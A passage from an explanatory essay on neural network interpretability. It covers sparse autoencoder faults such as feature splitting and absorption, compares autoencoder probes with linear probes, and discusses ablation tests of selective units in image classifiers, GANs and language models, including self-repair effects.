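| 1.0 million | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million |

A concept had a 50% chance of having its own direction if it appeared slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of working directions. For the largest autoencoder, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require about a billion working directions.

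This resembles the toy model's prediction that training leaves out rare concepts, but here the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the language model. Both were trained on similar text, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* can't separate the two possible causes. The boroughs suggest that the autoencoder is at least partly responsible, since the language model could name all of them.

An autoencoder can also represent a concept by combining directions. For example, a direction for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The lack of a direction for cars is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, especially if the autoencoder's training data contained few cars.

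### Directions that split and absorb one another

Larger autoencoders find more concepts, but they also split the ones that smaller autoencoders found. The smallest autoencoder had one direction for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes this splitting and two related faults. In absorption, a general direction stops responding to some cases because more specialised directions cover them. In composition, concepts that often appear together merge into one direction.

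The activity penalty that uncovers a car direction can also cause absorption. Suppose a taxi's activations consist of a "car" part of length 3 and a "taxi" part of length 3, at right angles to each other. Representing the taxi with both directions gives a penalty of 6, while using a single direction for the whole taxi gives about 4.2. Training may then produce a "car" direction that responds to every car except taxis. That direction would have high precision but miss part of the class, like a unit that responds only to side views.

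Klotz and colleagues allow for this by matching each concept to a group of directions. Their program picks the direction that best matches the images with the concept, sets aside the images that direction covers, and picks the direction that best matches the rest. It stops when adding another direction no longer improves the F1 score. On two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, groups consistently matched the labels better than single directions. This suggests that requiring one direction per concept is often too strict, even after an autoencoder has separated the mixed units.

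Larger autoencoders matched the labels better still, partly because they offer more directions to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder, the same idea as searching a network with random weights in 2012. They also edited photographs to change one thing at a time, such as giving a plain-bellied bird a striped belly. The matched directions in the largest autoencoders tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so the team recommends a moderate size.

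Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also find different directions if they start from different random weights. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency, reports that a suitable design can reach about 0.80 on a measure of agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.97 on artificial data when the autoencoder had exactly as many directions as there were concepts to find. In real language models, agreement was higher for directions that were active more often. A direction for a rare concept is thus less likely to reappear in a second run than one for a common concept, and a search for a rare class would need several runs.

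### Autoencoders against plain probes

If autoencoders recover the concepts that a network uses, their directions should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included identifying sentences containing "living room" and recognising front-page headlines. They expected autoencoders to help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable.

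They simulated a researcher choosing among five ordinary kinds of classifier, then added probes that used 16 or 128 autoencoder directions to the options. For each task, the researcher chose the method that did best on held-back data, and the team measured that method's accuracy on fresh examples. The researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without those probes. Autoencoder probes also gave no overall benefit when the team reduced the number of examples or made one answer much rarer than the other. When the team deliberately put wrong labels in the training data, the autoencoder probes did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

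In the "living room" task, a single direction scored 0.99 out of 1 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher who tested only English would have mistaken it for a nearly perfect detector of living rooms. It seems to have detected an English phrase, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge direction responded in several languages.

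Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the advantage came from an unusual dataset or a weak baseline. In their own comparison, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token in the text but the ordinary probes could not, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token.

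The strongest reply is that autoencoders were not mainly meant for probing. They can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, while a probe can only find what someone has labelled. In one dataset, a direction that responded to punctuation separated ChatGPT's text from human text, because the ChatGPT text usually ended with a full stop and the human text more often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found this flaw in the dataset with an ordinary probe, but they accept that autoencoders make it convenient to examine several independent clues at once.

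They also caution against reading their results as a rejection of autoencoders. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly, because an ordinary linear probe can already find a useful direction when it has enough labels. Labels are easy to obtain for a question about cars, so it makes sense to start with a probe.

### Image and language models in 2026

Newer designs have made autoencoders more consistent without clearly making their directions better detectors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a different method to find directions that agree more closely between runs. On six collections of images and the same 113 language tasks, probes limited to one or five of these directions came close to those using the best autoencoders, and beat them in several cases. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) changed the training objective and compared the result with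 a standard autoencoder on a small language model. The change did not improve probes limited to one, two or five directions.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to judge autoencoders for image networks. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three networks, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. To score them, they adapted the test in which a language model describes a direction and then predicts its activations. Their version uses captions for small patches of each image, and they checked it with human participants. Standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations and how few directions it uses at once, did not correlate with the new score or with one another, so an autoencoder that scores best on one measure may score poorly on another.

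Klotz and colleagues found a more basic problem. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

Researchers are also still studying the older faults. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the inner workings of networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They discuss dead and duplicate directions, splitting, absorption and differences between runs, and ask whether the data determine a unique set of directions.

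Part of the difficulty may be the assumption that each concept has a single direction. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work on concepts that occupy several dimensions or that no weighted sum can separate, and a proposal to study whole curved regions of activations rather than single directions. For a concept like the angle of a car, the activations might trace a loop as the car turns through a full circle. An autoencoder could cover that loop only with several directions, each for a limited range of angles.

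## Testing whether the network uses a detector unit

A unit can respond reliably to a concept without affecting anything the network does. The face unit from 2012 is an extreme case. It was in the top layer of the YouTube network, and each stage rebuilt its input from the filter responses, not from the pooled responses that came after them. Switching the face unit off would therefore have left every reconstruction unchanged. No other calculation depended on it until Le and colleagues added an output layer to sort ImageNet images into categories.

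A unit in the middle of a network can detect a concept but have little or no effect on the output. The weights that connect it to later units may be close to zero, its effects along different paths may cancel out, or other units may supply the same information. Labelled searches and probes use only activations, so a researcher has to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the output to test whether the network uses the unit.

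### Switching units off and on

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that no longer depends on whether the concept is present. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four versions. Suppose a unit gives 9 for a picture of a car in a street and averages 2 over all pictures:

| Method | What replaces the activation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
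| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a separate set of inputs | 2 |
| Resampling | Its activation for some other input | 1, from a picture of a kitchen |
| Patching | Its activation for a chosen input | 0.5, from the same street without the car |

Setting the unit to a value it almost never produces could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to cars. Patching in its value from a closely matched picture largely avoids this problem.

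Forced activation is the opposite test. The researcher sets the unit to a high value for an input without the concept, and checks whether the network behaves as if the concept were there. The two tests can disagree. Suppose units A and B both respond to cars, and a later unit depends on them in one of these ways:

| The later unit responds when | A switched off, car in the picture | A forced on, no car in the picture |
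|---|---|---|
| A is active | Response disappears | Response appears |
| A or B is active | No change | Response appears |
| A and B are both active | Response disappears | No change |
| B is active | No change | No change |

A is idle only in the last row, but a researcher who tried only ablation would also call it idle in the second.

Both tests need comparisons. Changing the same number of randomly chosen units shows how much damage any change would do, and measuring other concepts shows whether the damage is specific. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes the second comparison within a single input. Its network solves number puzzles, and the test used 1,000 boards on which two cells could each be filled in with certainty. Switching off the unit or units for one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59, while the score for the other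 cell's digit rose slightly. An equivalent test for a car unit would use a photograph of a car and a face, and ablating the unit should affect only the network's recognition of the car.

### Deleting selective units from image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the most important. They scored selectivity with the class selectivity index. To measure importance, they set units to zero one at a time in three image classifiers and measured how much the error on test images rose. In a check on one type of network, fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

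The index and the damage did not clearly rise together, as they would if selective units mattered most. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the rank correlation between them was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. There was no relationship in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

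Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or computing pictures that excite them, may be misleading. They suggested that such units might even harm a network. The faults of the index don't account for the result, because a measure that also counts information about several classes led to similar findings. But the negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came mostly from early layers. In later layers, where object detectors are more likely, selectivity and importance were unrelated. They also measured selectivity only for the classes that the networks had to name, not for concepts such as wheels or snow that help to identify several classes.

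### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that developed with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

With α at zero, this is ordinary training. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting points. These are the average results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

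| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as with α = 0 |
| 5 | Higher than with α = 0 | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third slightly improved the network, and reducing it by two thirds did not harm it. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested.

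Training might have moved the selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. However, the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where one would most expect to find detectors for whole objects.

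These results show that a classifier can work without very selective units if its training discourages them, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. A network trained under the penalty could learn another solution during training, whereas a network that loses a unit after training has no opportunity to learn one.

### Average accuracy and accuracy on one class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the deletion experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Deleting it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

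Both results are correct, because when every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (drop for class 1 + … + drop for class 365) / 365

Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365 = 0.10 points, about half of the overall drop. Even if removing a unit reduced one class from perfect accuracy to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points if no other class changed. Small gains in other classes can make the overall drop even smaller.

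Removing a less selective unit may slightly reduce accuracy on a hundred classes, and so lower average accuracy more than removing a selective one. Zhou and colleagues found that, across the network, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, much as picking the best of many units exaggerates a detector's accuracy. If ablation randomly changed the answer for 10 of the 200 test images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, accuracy on a typical class would move by 1.6 points and the worst of the 365 would drop by nearly 5. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in some class, so chance probably doesn't explain most of these drops. Zhou and colleagues also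 found that removing the ten units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by over 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar test on VGG-16, again with 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much the network's ability to recognise ski resorts suffered without each one. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. To avoid choosing units that mattered only by luck, the team ranked them on training images and measured the effect on new ones:

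| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and 20 units accounted for nearly all of it. The same was true of other scenes. Without the 20 units most important to a scene, accuracy for that scene averaged 53.0%.

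Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Losing the ski resort class completely could lower it by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy must have fallen on other scenes too, perhaps those with snow or mountains.

Bau and colleagues chose these units for their importance and only then checked what the units responded to. Their result is good evidence that the network relies heavily on a few units to recognize each scene, but weaker evidence about whether it uses a unit that someone picks because it looks like a detector. They did find, however, that units important to many scenes tended to match a labelled concept more closely.

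### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

An image generator provides a more direct test, because the effect of changing a unit is visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures without using labels. In this network, a "tree unit" is one whose activation map matches where trees will appear. Such units are not detectors in the usual sense, since the picture doesn't exist until the network has finished.

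Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, the first paper on these experiments, combined both kinds of test into one score:

effect = (amount of concept with the units forced on − amount with them off) / normal amount

If trees cover 12% of the picture with the units forced on, 4% with them off and 8% normally, the effect is (12 − 4) / 8 = 1. Units that can add trees but are not needed for them could get the same score, so it helps to report the increase from forcing the units on separately from the decrease from turning them off.

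In the 2020 experiments, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must contribute to trees. (The DeepLearning.AI article *What One Neuron Knows* attributes the 53.3% figure to a single unit in a kitchen generator, apparently by mistake.)

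The team then forced 20 door units to activate at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and their size and style suited each building. Doors almost never appeared in trees or the sky. Later layers evidently combined the door signal with information about its surroundings. A researcher who activated the units only in the sky would have concluded that they did nothing.

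### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit with a similar influence over text. They trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to its activations, with a penalty that favoured using few units, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment.

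A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. A classifier that could use all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. So almost everything the network retained about sentiment was available from one unit, but this doesn't show whether the network used that unit.

To test whether the network used the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed it at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. Fixing it at +1 produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at −1 produced mostly complaints. The unit did not fully control the sentiment, since some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences. One called its product a "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib.

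However, Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing the unit had unclear effects on performance. Both findings can be true if other units also carry some information about sentiment, as when either A or B is enough in the example above.

### When other parts make up for the loss

In large language models, removing one part can change what later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a model with 7 billion weights as it completed 1,209 factual statements. The researchers ablated one attention layer at a time (these layers bring in information from earlier words) and compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's chosen word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond.

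For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input. When the team ablated layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. In other cases, later layers that normally lowered the score of the most likely word lowered it less.

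*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple account of the second case. Suppose an early part of the network adds 10 to a word's score, and a later part subtracts 7 in response, for a net gain of 3. If a researcher removes the early part, the later part stops subtracting 7, so the score falls by only 3, even though the early part's direct contribution was 10.

McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a part is, the more likely the network is to withstand its loss, which affects earlier deletion studies, including the one by Morcos and colleagues. Their evidence comes from whole layers of a language model, but if the same holds for units in image classifiers, it would weaken any link between how selective a unit is and how much damage deleting it does.

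Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later parts don't switch to a new role at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two units accounted for between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The team set these main units to a range of values and measured the contribution of other units and directions further on:

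contribution = c + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the main units. It is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when the main units have the values they would have for the opposite statement. If a later unit contributes c + γλ, with c = 1 and γ = −3, its contribution is −2 normally, 1 after the signal is removed and 4 after it is reversed. The unit follows the same line throughout, though someone who measured only the first two points might think that a backup had switched on.

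The team tested 81 later units and directions, selected because their weights connected them to words for truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. The proportions may differ for units and directions selected in other ways. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between quite well, but the formula stops working when λ goes far below −1, so it may not predict the effects of strong steering.

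On this account, ablation and steering are the same operation at different strengths. A report that a unit was "ablated" is therefore incomplete without the replacement value, because setting a unit to zero may remove its signal for one input and reverse it for another.

Removing parts in sequence can reveal compensation that a single ablation would miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main parts responsible for a behaviour, then tests which seemingly weak parts have become important. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten attention heads (components of attention layers) one after another. As the removals continued, the net response from backup heads grew, and heads that had been suppressing the output almost stopped doing so.

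### Removing groups of units from large models

Recent experiments often remove groups of units, partly because other units can compensate when a single one is removed. Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of units mattered most and replaced those units' activations with ones from a slightly altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language units and weakest for physical and social reasoning. As with the bed unit, an average over all the tasks would have hidden most of this difference.

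Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing units associated with the "agent" of a sentence, the one who performs the action, lowered performance at identifying such roles by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many weights. The larger model may have spread the information over more units, or its remaining units may have been better able to compensate for the removed ones.

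In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. Their program estimated which units influenced the next word in each of 10 million texts, and grouped those that were often influential in the same texts. One group has six units, in six different layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" was "essential", but it changed to "crucial" without the six units.

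The team tested the group on 8,000 texts that ended in "an". They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change:

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six units | 4.99 |
| Remove six random units | Near 0 for most texts |
| Keep only the six units and four that matter for much other text | 0.053 |

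The six layers have 86,016 units of this kind, so nearly all of them could be removed without much effect on this prediction. The group also passes both kinds of comparison, since random units had little effect and nearly all the texts on which the group was necessary and sufficient ended in "an".

Shilov and colleagues then removed every possible combination of the six units, with the rest of those layers still switched off. On 100 texts, the average KL divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none, but it stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any single unit was missing. Even the unit that worked best alone could be removed with little effect, because two of the others could produce most of the same effect. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Deleting units one at a time would therefore identify that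 copying unit as essential but probably miss all six of the "an" units.
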